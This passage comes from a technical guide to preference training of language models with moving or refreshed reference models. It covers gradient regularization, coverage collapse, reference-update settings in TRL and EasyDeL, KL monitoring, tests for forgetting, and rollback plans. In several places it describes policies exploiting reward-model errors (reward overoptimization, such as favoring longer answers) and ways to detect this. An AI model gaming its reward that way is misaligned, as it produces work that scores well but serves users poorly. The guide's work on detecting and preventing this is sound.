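The other half of the argument is that a flat optimum produces few such pairs. This assumes that answers are points in a continuous space with random noise around an average, and text doesn't work like that. A flat optimum can also be wrong. A reward model that slightly favors longer answers everywhere has no sharp peak to avoid, and a policy could exploit it for a long time without any sign of it in its gradient.

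The measurements come from one run and show only that the three quantities moved together. *Gradient regularization* is a more direct test, because it penalizes steepness itself:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

$J(\theta)$ is the policy's average reward, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. The method estimates this penalty's gradient by computing the reward gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again. It then restores the weights before the real update. This requires an extra pass through the model but removes the need for a reference.

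Gradient regularization scored highest at all three sizes on AlpacaFarm. In the earlier school-mathematics experiment, which used a language model as the judge, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% under a KL penalty. These results support the idea that avoiding steep regions can reduce overoptimization.

They don't show that refreshes work for the same reason. In a side experiment on summarization with Pythia 1B, gradient regularization scored 58.4% at its best setting. If this is the same gold win rate as in the main comparison, it is below both ordinary GRPO (62.2%) and GRPO with refreshes (78.1%). Each setting had only one run, which may have been shorter, but the result suggests that flatness accounts for only part of the benefit of refreshing.

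Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm process for Qwen 1.5B three times, including training the SFT and reward models, and the results support the same conclusion.

| Method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Refreshed reference | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Refreshing the reference helped only in the third run, which seems to have had the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularization beat the fixed reference in all three. If the main benefit of refreshing were to steer the policy away from the reward model's mistakes, it should help more when the reward model is weak. Three runs are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to rely on refreshes to make up for a poor reward model.

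The flatness explanation does correctly predict the effect of the interval on summarization. When each run had 1,500 steps, longer intervals generally gave a better gold score at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because longer intervals, such as 400, made training too expensive.

### How training can lose the best answer

The explanation of Huang and colleagues would apply even if the reward were perfect. It concerns *coverage*, the policy's chance of producing an optimal answer. For a policy $\pi$, they measure it by

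$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of highest-scoring answers to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a lower number is better. If the best answer has a probability of one in six, $C_\pi$ is 6.

Coverage can get worse even as the average reward rises. In one example, a prompt has 102 possible answers. The best answer earns a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 6.25%. The second-best earns 0.8 and starts at 33.3%. The remaining 100 earn nothing.

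The average reward at the start is 0.33, so both good answers are above average, but the policy samples the second much more often. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the gradient raises an answer's score by its probability times its advantage over the average. The increase is 0.042 for the best answer and 0.157 for the second. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.36, but the probability of the best answer falls to 6.16%.

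This can continue for a long time. The second answer becomes dominant, the average reward settles near 0.8, and the best answer becomes so rare that the policy gets almost no signal from it. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

Their theorem shows how bad it can get. They construct a similar problem in which the best answer starts at one in six and the second at one in three. Let ε be the largest acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward, and let the second answer earn 1 − 3ε. To reach this accuracy and stay there, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy that gives the best answer a probability below

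$$7\,e^{-1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

The number of steps grows at the same exponential rate. The next table gives numerical values from the theorem, using the largest allowed learning rate (0.2).

| Accepted shortfall ε | Reward of the second answer | Best answer falls below | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | No useful bound | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.26% | About 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | About 1 in 10 billion | About 57 billion |

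The exponential growth is dramatic only when the second answer is almost as good as the best. In the last row, a policy that always gives the second answer loses just 0.0003 in reward. The theorem proves that collapse is possible, but not that it is common or harmful in practice. The example with a reward gap of 0.2 shows that a milder form of collapse can occur when the reward loss is large enough to matter.

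A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. Getting within ε of the maximum reward in this problem requires a β of at most about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak starts to raise the best answer's probability only after that answer has become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues point out that online versions of DPO can collapse in the same way if they keep a fixed reference.

### Approximate policy mirror descent

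Their remedy is *approximate policy mirror descent*. It divides training into rounds:

1. Copy the current policy into the reference.
2. Train on the reward with a strong penalty for leaving this reference.
3. Stop when the policy is close to the best solution for the round, then start the next one.

The strong penalty protects the best answer because the ideal solution to a round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. This factor depends only on the reward, so being common gives an answer no advantage. In the 102-answer example with β = 1.28, fully solving the first round would raise the best answer's probability from 6.25% to 10.0%.

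Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors build up. The main theorem says how small they must be. Let $C_0$ be the coverage of the starting model and $T$ the number of rounds. If the KL divergence of each new policy from that round's ideal solution is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_0\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

then the final policy's average reward is within $\beta\log(2C_0)/T$ of the maximum. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the starting model did.

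With $C_0 = 6$, β = 1 and ten rounds, the final shortfall is at most 0.25, and the guarantee about optimal answers covers at least 72% of prompts. But each round must end within a KL divergence of about 0.000008 from its ideal solution. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 would take 249 rounds and an even smaller error in each. Common recipes take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, so they don't solve each round nearly as accurately as the theorem requires.

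This theorem applies to any type of policy that meets the condition. To show that an algorithm can meet it in a reasonable number of steps, Huang and colleagues return to their simplified model with fixed features and a linear reward. There, the number of steps needed by a version of PPO with refreshes and no clipping grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially. They prove similar results for the Kimi loss. The analysis treats a whole answer as one choice, so it doesn't cover the token-by-token effects of long reasoning.

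They tested the method on the 102-answer problem using exact gradients, not on a language model. With a fixed reference, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Refreshing the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and refreshing it every ten steps to 520.

The shortest of these intervals worked best in the small problem, but longer intervals did better in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs. The rewards may explain the difference. In the small problem the reward is exact, so reaching its maximum sooner is always better. In summarization the reward model makes mistakes, and training longer between refreshes seems to leave the policy in a region where the reward model makes fewer of them. Coverage is also less useful with a flawed reward model, because the "optimal" answer is the one with the highest score, which may not be a good answer.

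The theory relies on a strong penalty, with β close to the size of the reward differences, so it fits some refreshed runs better than others. Ackermann and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 0.5, which is at least a substantial penalty, but *Scaling Up RL* used 0.0001. With β that small, the ideal solution to the first round would already put almost all the probability on correct answers, so the penalty would do little to keep each round's changes small. Coverage preservation is therefore unlikely to explain the recovery on Codeforces.

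## Choosing when and how far to move the reference

Using a moving reference means choosing how often to change it and how much of the policy to put into it each time. Published values for these settings are hard to compare because papers use different batch sizes, dataset sizes and definitions, so it helps to convert them to common units first.

### Converting published settings

Let $N$ be the number of training steps between updates and $\alpha$ the policy's share in each update. A reference refresh has $\alpha = 1$. In a long run, the reference trails the policy by an average of

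$$\text{lag} = N\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \frac{N-1}{2}$$

steps. The first term comes from the older weights that remain in the mixture, and the second from the wait between updates.

| Setting | Length of run | Updates in the run | Average lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, refresh every 512 steps, dialogue | 1,256 steps | 2 | 256 |
| TR-DPO, refresh every 512 steps, summaries | 573 steps | 1 | 256 |
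| TR-DPO, refresh every 32 steps, UltraFeedback | 478 steps | 14 | 16 |
| TR-DPO, soft update with $\alpha = 0.6$ at every step | Any | One per step | 0.7 |
| EMA-PG, decay rate 0.99, every 10 steps | Long | One per 10 steps | About 1,000 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained TR-DPO for one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, so the size of the dataset determined the number of steps. With batches of 64, an interval of 512 steps between reference updates would cover half as many pairs.

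Step counts can still be misleading, because the learning rate changes during a run. In the TR-DPO runs, it rose during a 100-step warm-up and then fell steadily. Only about 1.4% of the run's total learning rate (summed over all steps) remained after the single refresh on summaries, while 38% and 4% remained after the two refreshes on dialogue. On UltraFeedback, three of the 14 refreshes came during the warm-up. The share of the total learning rate that remains is a better guide than the step number, because a refresh can only matter if the policy still changes afterwards.

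The mixing weight also has opposite meanings in different papers. In TR-DPO, $\alpha$ multiplies the policy's weights, while Zhang and Ba use $\eta$ for the share that the old anchor keeps. Their recommended $\eta = 0.99$ is therefore equivalent to $\alpha = 0.01$. Entering 0.99 as $\alpha$, with the same ten-step interval, would give a lag of about 5 steps instead of 1,000.

### What the libraries do

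TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training, has an option for moving the reference in DPO, which is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, switching it on mixes 60% of the policy into the reference every 512 steps.

This matches neither version of TR-DPO, because it takes the mixing weight from the soft update and the interval from the hard one. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends the same combination for reproducing the TR-DPO paper, and older wording in the *TRL documentation* attributes it to that paper.

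In a long run with TRL's default settings, the reference lags the policy by an average of about 600 steps, compared with less than one for the soft update in the paper. One pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128 ends before the first update at step 512, so the reference never moves and the run is plain DPO.

The recipe also leaves out the batch size. With TRL's default of eight pairs per step on a single GPU, one pass through the dialogue data would take 20,100 steps and update the reference 39 times instead of twice.

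The published soft update uses an interval of 1 and a mixing weight of 0.6, while the hard update uses an interval of 512 and a weight of 1.

However, the original experiments may have mixed the weights less often than the paper describes, as both the uneven scores for soft updates discussed earlier and the training times suggest. Mixing at every step would mean 478 updates on UltraFeedback, compared with 14 refreshes at an interval of 32 steps, yet soft updates lengthened DPO training by only about one percentage point more than refreshes did. Neither observation proves this, so a careful reproduction should test both mixing at every step and mixing less often.

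Another library, EasyDeL, also leaves reference updates off by default, with a mixing weight of 0.9 and an interval of 64 steps. The average lag is about 39 steps if 0.9 is the policy's share and about 610 if it is the old reference's share, so the code is worth checking before using the setting.

### Hard or soft

A refresh is easier to control because it happens at a known step, so one can test the policy first and save the old reference in case one needs to roll back the run. But it causes a sudden jump in the penalty or, in DPO, in the weight of each pair.

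Updating the reference as a slow average of the policy avoids the jump caused by a hard reset. It suits long reinforcement-learning runs, where the evidence for exponential moving average (EMA) anchors is strongest. But because the reference changes continuously, there is no natural point to inspect it before the policy moves on.

A fast soft update is the hardest choice to justify because, with a lag below one step, the reference is almost the same model as the policy and the penalty measures little difference between them. For a first DPO experiment, refreshing the reference a few times is simpler to run and interpret.

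### Fixed intervals and triggers

Updating the reference at a fixed interval is easy to reproduce but does not adjust to how training is going. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that long intervals may not carry over to other datasets and that a more adaptive rule may be necessary.

The NVIDIA team refreshed the reference model when the reward stalled, while Ackermann and colleagues deliberately kept training past that point. A compromise is to train for a set number of steps after the stall before refreshing. Waiting longer would have made little sense in the Codeforces run, where validation scores were already falling.

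**A KL threshold** moves the reference when the policy's KL divergence from it reaches a set value. This makes the moves more equal in size, but the policy may stop reaching the threshold. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 1, a threshold of 0.1 would trigger two moves and then no more, because the third round's optimum has a divergence of only about 0.09. A policy that drifts quickly instead triggers moves more often, and each move lets it drift further. A minimum interval between moves and a limit on the total divergence from the starting model would prevent this.

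The threshold is also a poor guide to the total divergence from the starting model. KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten moves with a KL of 0.1 each can end at a KL of about 10 from the starting model if they all go in the same direction, or about 1 if their directions are unrelated.

DPO has no reward curve, but TRL logs the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers. When a pair's difference reaches 1.1, its weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, which could serve as a trigger for refreshing the reference. This idea follows from the gradient formula and still needs an experiment. The logged difference drops to zero at every refresh even though the policy has not changed, so that drop is not a sign of failure.

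### Adjusting β and the learning rate

A moving reference usually needs a larger β. Based on the $\beta/i$ result, a starting point is the best β for a fixed reference multiplied by the planned number of rounds. A run with two refreshes has three rounds, so a fixed-reference β of 0.01 becomes 0.03.

One result fits this rule well. In the dialogue experiments, DPO at β = 0.01 and three-round TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL divergence from the starting model. The match may be partly luck, because the last round accounted for only 4% of the total learning rate and the soft version matched too. The rule also assumes that every round converges, so it probably gives too large a β for short rounds, and it is best to test one or two smaller values as well.

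For very small penalties, such as the β of 0.0001 in the NVIDIA runs, multiplying by the number of rounds changes little.

The learning rate can stay the same at first. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 1e-6 with both fixed and moving references. If the learning rate has to change, the interval between reference updates should change too. Halving the learning rate roughly halves how far the policy moves in a given number of steps, so doubling the interval keeps the gap between the policy and the reference about the same.

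Raising β also brings training closer to the stability limit, which depends on the learning rate multiplied by β. If the KL divergence from the reference starts to oscillate from step to step, lowering the learning rate is a reasonable first response.

### Whether to clear the optimizer state

The case for clearing Adam's running averages is stronger the longer they retain old gradients. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.95 for the squared gradients, which averages them over about 20 steps. TRL's default is 0.999, or about 1,000 steps, so that average still reflects the old reference long after a refresh.

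This can make the first steps after a refresh too large. In the earlier DPO example, a refresh raised a pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.5. Suppose every gradient becomes four times as large and keeps its direction. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the second average adjusts more slowly. If the second average has a decay rate of 0.95, steps grow to at most about 1.1 times their usual size, but with a rate of 0.999 they reach about 3.2 times after about 25 steps. Gradient clipping reduces the effect.

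Clearing Adam's running averages removes the mismatch, but the first step afterward moves each weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. The learning rate therefore needs a short warm-up after the averages are cleared.

For a healthy run, it seems best to keep the optimizer state and make its moving averages decay faster. Clearing the state makes more sense when training has gone wrong, because the averages may then include the gradients that caused the damage. The Codeforces recovery is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

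### When to stop moving the reference

The simplest way to limit the policy's total distance from the starting model is to fix the number of refreshes. One can also stop refreshing when the reference's divergence from the starting model passes a threshold, as Kang and colleagues did with image generators, or when the reference fails a test of fluency or other abilities. For an EMA anchor, stopping means setting $\eta$ to 1.

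If the last reference is already damaged, stopping there preserves the damage, so the run should go back to both an earlier policy and an earlier reference.

There is little reason to refresh the reference near the end of training. If less than about a tenth of the total learning rate remains, the policy will hardly move whichever reference it has.

### Memory, time and adapters

Moving the reference adds little training time. It added 3% to 4% for DPO. Soft updates added 6.9% for IPO and 7.4% for KTO, while refreshes added 3.3% and 3.7%. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took 3 to 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so even the largest increase was less than an hour.

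The reference's memory use can matter more. A reference with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in a 16-bit format or 32 GB in a 32-bit format. This adds 13% to 25% to the roughly 128 GB needed to train the policy entirely in 32-bit with Adam, which covers the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages but not intermediate results. A reference kept as a slow average of the policy needs the 32-bit format, which TRL uses by default if the user gives it a model's name.

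Computing all the reference probabilities in advance avoids most of this overhead but requires a fixed reference, so TRL doesn't allow it with a moving one.

Refreshing the reference at intervals makes it possible to train without keeping a second model in memory. Just after a refresh, the policy and the reference are identical, so the policy can compute the reference probabilities for all the pairs that training will use before the next refresh. In TRL, this would mean a separate run for each interval, with the optimizer state and learning-rate schedule carried over. This method doesn't work for a soft update at every step.

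Adapter training often uses the model with the adapter switched off as its reference, which is always the starting model. TRL therefore doesn't support a moving reference unless the run keeps a separate reference model. Custom code can keep a frozen copy of the adapter for the refreshed reference, which takes little memory.

Averaging adapters is less exact because LoRA stores each weight change as the product of two smaller matrices, and averaging the matrices separately doesn't average their products. With single numbers instead of matrices, the products 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 average to 5, but averaging each factor first gives 2 × 2 = 4.

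A run that stops and resumes also has to restore its moving reference. Hugging Face lists the model, optimizer and scheduler among the states that TRL reloads, but not the reference. Anyone resuming a run should therefore check that training hasn't reverted to a different reference without warning.

### A plan for one run

Suppose a team has an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the 61,135 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. With batches of 128, one pass takes 478 steps. The learning rate rises to 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps and then falls to zero. In earlier tests with a fixed reference, β = 0.01 worked best.

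1. **Choose the interval.** Refresh every 160 steps, with a mixing weight of 1. The two refreshes divide the total learning rate into rounds of 44%, 42% and 14%.
2. **Choose β.** Three rounds suggest a β of 0.03. The last round is short, so try 0.02 as well.
3. **Set up the controls.** Train with a fixed reference at β = 0.01 and again at about 0.003. The second control shows whether a weaker penalty alone would give the same gain.
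4. **Set the optimizer.** Use a decay rate of 0.95 for Adam's squared gradients in every run, and keep the optimizer state at each refresh. On eight GPUs, eight pairs per GPU and two accumulated batches give the required 128 pairs per step.
5. **Test before each refresh.** At steps 160 and 320, save the policy and the optimizer state, and test the policy's fluency and other abilities. If it fails, keep the old reference and look for the cause. TRL refreshes on a fixed schedule, so this step needs a small change to the training loop.
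6. **Compare the results.** Use prompts that played no part in choosing β, and a judge other than the one that labeled the pairs. Compare the policies at similar divergences from the starting model as well as at the end of training.

If the refreshed run beats both controls, the team can try an interval of 80 steps and then 32, which worked best in the published Llama-3 runs. If it only matches the control with the smaller β, the fixed reference is the better choice because it gives the same result with less to monitor.

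## Checking a run for drift and lost abilities

Training software usually logs only the policy's KL divergence from its current reference. Once the reference moves, this value no longer measures the policy's total drift, so the run also needs a KL measurement against the starting model and tests of what the policy can still do.

### Two KL measurements

The policy's KL divergence from the starting model, $\pi_0$, has two parts:

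$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The logged figure is only the first part. In the fifth round of the two-answer example, the logged part was 0.02 and the part left out was 1.43.

You can measure both by scoring the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts under all three models. The starting model can stay on disk between evaluations. Since KL adds up over tokens, longer answers raise it even if nothing else changes. At 0.1 per token, a 200-token answer has a total KL of 20 and a 400-token answer 40, so it helps to log the average per token as well as the total.

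It is also worth measuring the KL of the starting model from the policy, which uses answers sampled from the starting model. One can generate these answers once and score them again at every checkpoint. The two directions are sensitive to different changes:

| Change in the policy | KL of the policy from the starting model | KL of the starting model from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers become a stock phrase that the starting model wrote once in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
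| One type of answer falls from 20% to 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The usual direction reacts strongly to new, odd behaviour, and the opposite direction to behaviour that has disappeared.

### Fluency, length and variety

KL doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Other measurements can help, though each has a blind spot.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
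| Perplexity on held-out human text | A weaker grasp of ordinary language | Strange text that only the policy writes |
| Answer length | Padding, or answers that never end | Bad answers of normal length |
| Repeated phrases within an answer | Loops | A stock sentence that appears once in every answer |
| Self-BLEU (overlap between different answers) | Stock answers | The same idea in different words |
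| Pass@k | Loss of alternative solutions | Less reliable first attempts |

In the StackLLaMA experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.43 on human answers before reinforcement learning, 4.62 after PPO and 4.57 after Elastic Reset. These changes are small, but a policy can have an obvious fault even when perplexity barely changes. In the stock-phrase example above, perplexity on a 100-token human text would rise by only about 0.1%. Reading some of the policy's answers is a better way to find such faults. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one faulty answer.

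Pass@k should be reported with Pass@1. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and 50% for the second. On HumanEval, StackLLaMA's Pass@10 fell from 12.7% to 10.7% after PPO and was 13.0% after Elastic Reset. Pass@1 followed a similar pattern. The drop in Pass@10 after PPO amounts to only about three problems. Pass@k is useless for multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

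### Plotting reward against drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that comparing final checkpoints is misleading because the stopping point is arbitrary. Runs seldom converge, and developers stop them before the drift becomes too severe. In the translation experiment, training with the KL penalty ended at 33.2 BLEU in German and 30.8 in English, while multitask training ended at 32.2 and 35.2. Neither method scored higher in both languages, and stopping earlier or later could have changed either pair of scores.

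Policy resets add to the problem. In this experiment, the final evaluation of Elastic Reset came only 4,000 steps after a reset. With a moving reference, the main difficulty is that the policy has often moved further by a given step than it would have with a fixed reference, so comparing runs at the same step means comparing policies at different distances from their starting points.

The solution is to evaluate many checkpoints from each run and plot drift against reward, which gives a curve for each run. In the translation experiment, Elastic Reset had the least drift at every German score it reached, so its advantage didn't depend on when the last evaluation took place.

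Two curves can also cross, as in this invented example:

| Reward | KL from the starting model, run A | KL from the starting model, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 20 | 13 |

If the KL must not exceed 6, run A is better, because it reaches a reward of about 2.7 against 2.5 for run B. If the application needs a reward of 3.5, run B reaches it with less drift. The pattern was similar on StackLLaMA, where Elastic Reset was level with PPO or slightly worse at low rewards but drifted much less at high ones. Near the point where the curves cross, the gap between them may be smaller than the differences between random seeds.

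Plotting an independent judge's score on the horizontal axis makes overoptimization visible, because the curve turns back to the left once quality starts to fall. If the axis shows the reward used in training, the curve keeps moving right. Noukhovitch and colleagues scored the final StackLLaMA models with three reward models trained from different seeds, and found average gains of 0.96 for Elastic Reset and 0.81 for PPO. This check was only partly independent, because reward models trained on the same preferences can share the same mistakes.

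Plotting KL on the vertical axis makes any method that moves the model further look worse, even if the movement does no harm. A second plot should replace KL with a score on abilities that training didn't target.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the strongest evidence that GRPO preserves a model's existing abilities better than SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks than the SFT models did, even without a KL penalty.

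To find out why, they built a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forgetting on clothing images followed a single curve when plotted against KL(starting model ‖ trained policy), measured on the new task. This KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, KL in the opposite direction explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%.

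SFT on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The link between KL and forgetting therefore doesn't seem to be due only to differences between the two training methods.

These results are a reason for caution about moving the reference, because if two policies learn the same task equally well, the one that has moved further from the starting model should have forgotten more. This concern is weaker when training uses an exact right-or-wrong reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with such a reward converges to the fully correct policy nearest to the starting model. Ideal refreshes converge to the same policy, since over many rounds $\pi_0\,e^{\,i\,r/\beta}$ approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers. Graded scores from a learned reward model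 provide no such stopping point.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they doubt that KL explains the difference. Across two small models, three training tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. Pooling the tasks probably understates the link, because KL was far larger on the arithmetic puzzles than on the other tasks. The correlations for the individual tasks, calculated from the published results, are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, though each is based on only six runs.

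Those correlations mostly reflect the large gap between reinforcement learning and SFT. In six comparisons between SFT on the starting model's own correct answers and SFT on a stronger model's answers, the run with the larger KL forgot more in only two. A KL threshold also doesn't carry over from one task to another. Llama-3.2-1B reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing on other tasks, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions and lost 14 points.

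Chen and colleagues credit *on-policy data*, answers the current policy has just generated, with reducing forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction-following. SFT on answers from the starting model caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it to little or none.

This affects the choice between moving-reference methods. GRPO with refreshes or an EMA anchor always trains on new answers, which may protect other abilities even as the policy moves further. TR-DPO also lets the policy move further, but it reuses a fixed set of answers and so lacks that protection. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, which also learns from fixed pairs, forgot about as much as SFT. Neither study tested TR-DPO, but together their results suggest collecting new pairs when refreshing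 the reference.

On-policy training isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read both images and text on five reasoning tasks in turn. Without a KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 59.3% accuracy when tested on each task right after training on it, and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a penalty, it averaged 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty seems to have helped here, but across three model sizes they found no consistent gain in final accuracy.

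Their explanation is that the penalty covers only prompts from the current task. In their formula, it compares the policy with the model from the end of the previous task, so every new task begins with a reference refresh. The KL that limits forgetting uses prompts from the *old* task and answers from the old model. For a reward between 0 and 1, the possible loss on that task is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}$$

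At a KL of 2 or above, the bound from Pinsker's inequality is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Most real runs probably have a KL far above 2, so the formula is more useful for choosing prompts than for certifying that a model is safe. If the policy must keep its coding ability, some of the prompts used to measure KL should be about code.

Luo and colleagues' method protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Compared with GSPO, another reinforcement-learning method, it kept the KL on old-task prompts much lower and reached a higher final accuracy (67.3% against 55.9%).

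KL is probably best used as an alarm. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that helpfulness fell consistently when KL from the model before fine-tuning was around 0.3 per token, and that larger models lost less at a given KL. The level will differ for other data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that in a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities than SFT did, which suggests one reason why KL is an incomplete check. Direct tests are also necessary because a policy can pass a KL check on one set of prompts and still lose an ability that those prompts don't use.

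### How many test questions are enough

Suppose the starting model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a loss of 2 points would matter. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a loss at the 5% significance level (two-sided). If each model answers its own random set of questions, the required number per model is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot 2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{7.85\times 0.42}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}200$$

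where $p$ is the accuracy and $d$ the loss to detect.

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which only one model is correct. Then

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

With $q = 0.10$, this is about 2,000 questions. On average, only the starting model would be right on 120 of them, and only the policy on 80. If the models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the required number of questions would double to about 4,000.

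The same formula shows what existing tests can detect, again with 10% disagreement:

| Test | Questions | Smallest loss with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | About 7 points |
| Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| GSM8K | About 1,320 | 2.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues' MMLU questions | 2,042 | 2.0 points |

An ability can decline without a test finding a significant loss, so the confidence interval is more informative than the significance result alone. Suppose two checkpoints take a 2,000-question test, and each is correct on 100 of the 200 questions that only one of them answers correctly. The estimated difference in accuracy is zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way. This rules out a 2-point loss but not a 1-point loss. The result applies only to those two checkpoints, since another training run could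 turn out differently.

The choice of test subjects matters as much as the number of questions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), supervised training on invented news stories cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on difficult mathematics from 49.9 to 24.5 and its instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8. Its score on Big Bench Hard, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, fell by only 1.4 points. The proposed explanation is that abilities acquired late in training are more fragile. It therefore makes sense to test instruction-following, mathematics and code separately.

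### Warning signs and rolling back

A bad refresh can look like an improvement, because the logged KL drops to zero even if the new reference is a degraded model. Only the tests before each refresh can detect the degradation. With an EMA anchor, the tests should run at regular intervals.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The policy fails a fluency or ability test before a refresh | Cancel the refresh. Return to the last checkpoint that passed and look for the cause. |
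| The reference itself is already degraded | Restore the reference as well as the policy, or the penalty will pull the policy back towards the bad model. |
| Words or phrases repeat | Roll back, then raise β or update the reference more slowly. |
| Answers keep growing | Compare quality at equal length. If the extra text adds nothing, penalize length or correct the reward. Roll back if many answers reach the length limit. |
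| The training reward rises while an independent judge's score falls | Return to the checkpoint with the judge's best score. Label some of the policy's recent answers and retrain the reward model before continuing. |
| Text stays fluent but another ability declines | Roll back, then add training data for that ability or strengthen the tie to the starting model. |

When the reward model and the judge disagree, checking the reward model's error is useful but can't replace the judge. In summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that, at the same reward-model error, runs that refreshed the reference model could reach higher gold scores than runs that didn't.

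Results from supervised training support the last response in the table. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested *approximate replay*, which mixes in text similar to the model's earlier training data. Combining replay with a KL penalty at β = 0.001 cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. At β = 0.01, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less. The same combination might help in preference training, but the best β could be quite different.

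One failed test doesn't always justify a rollback. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the policy has lost nothing. Unless the damage is obvious, it is better to pause the run and repeat the failed test with new questions.

A rollback works only if the run has saved everything it needs:

1. Save the policy, reference, optimizer state and position in the data before every refresh. For an EMA anchor, save them at each test.
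2. Keep the latest set that passed all the tests, even after newer ones exist. Damage may have begun before the most recent refresh.
3. Restore the whole set together, and repeat the failed test to confirm that the ability has returned.
4. Change the likely cause before resuming. Otherwise the run will probably fail again in the same way.
5. If it fails again, keep the last good reference fixed for the rest of the run. If even that doesn't help, the reward or the preference data is a more likely cause than the refresh schedule.
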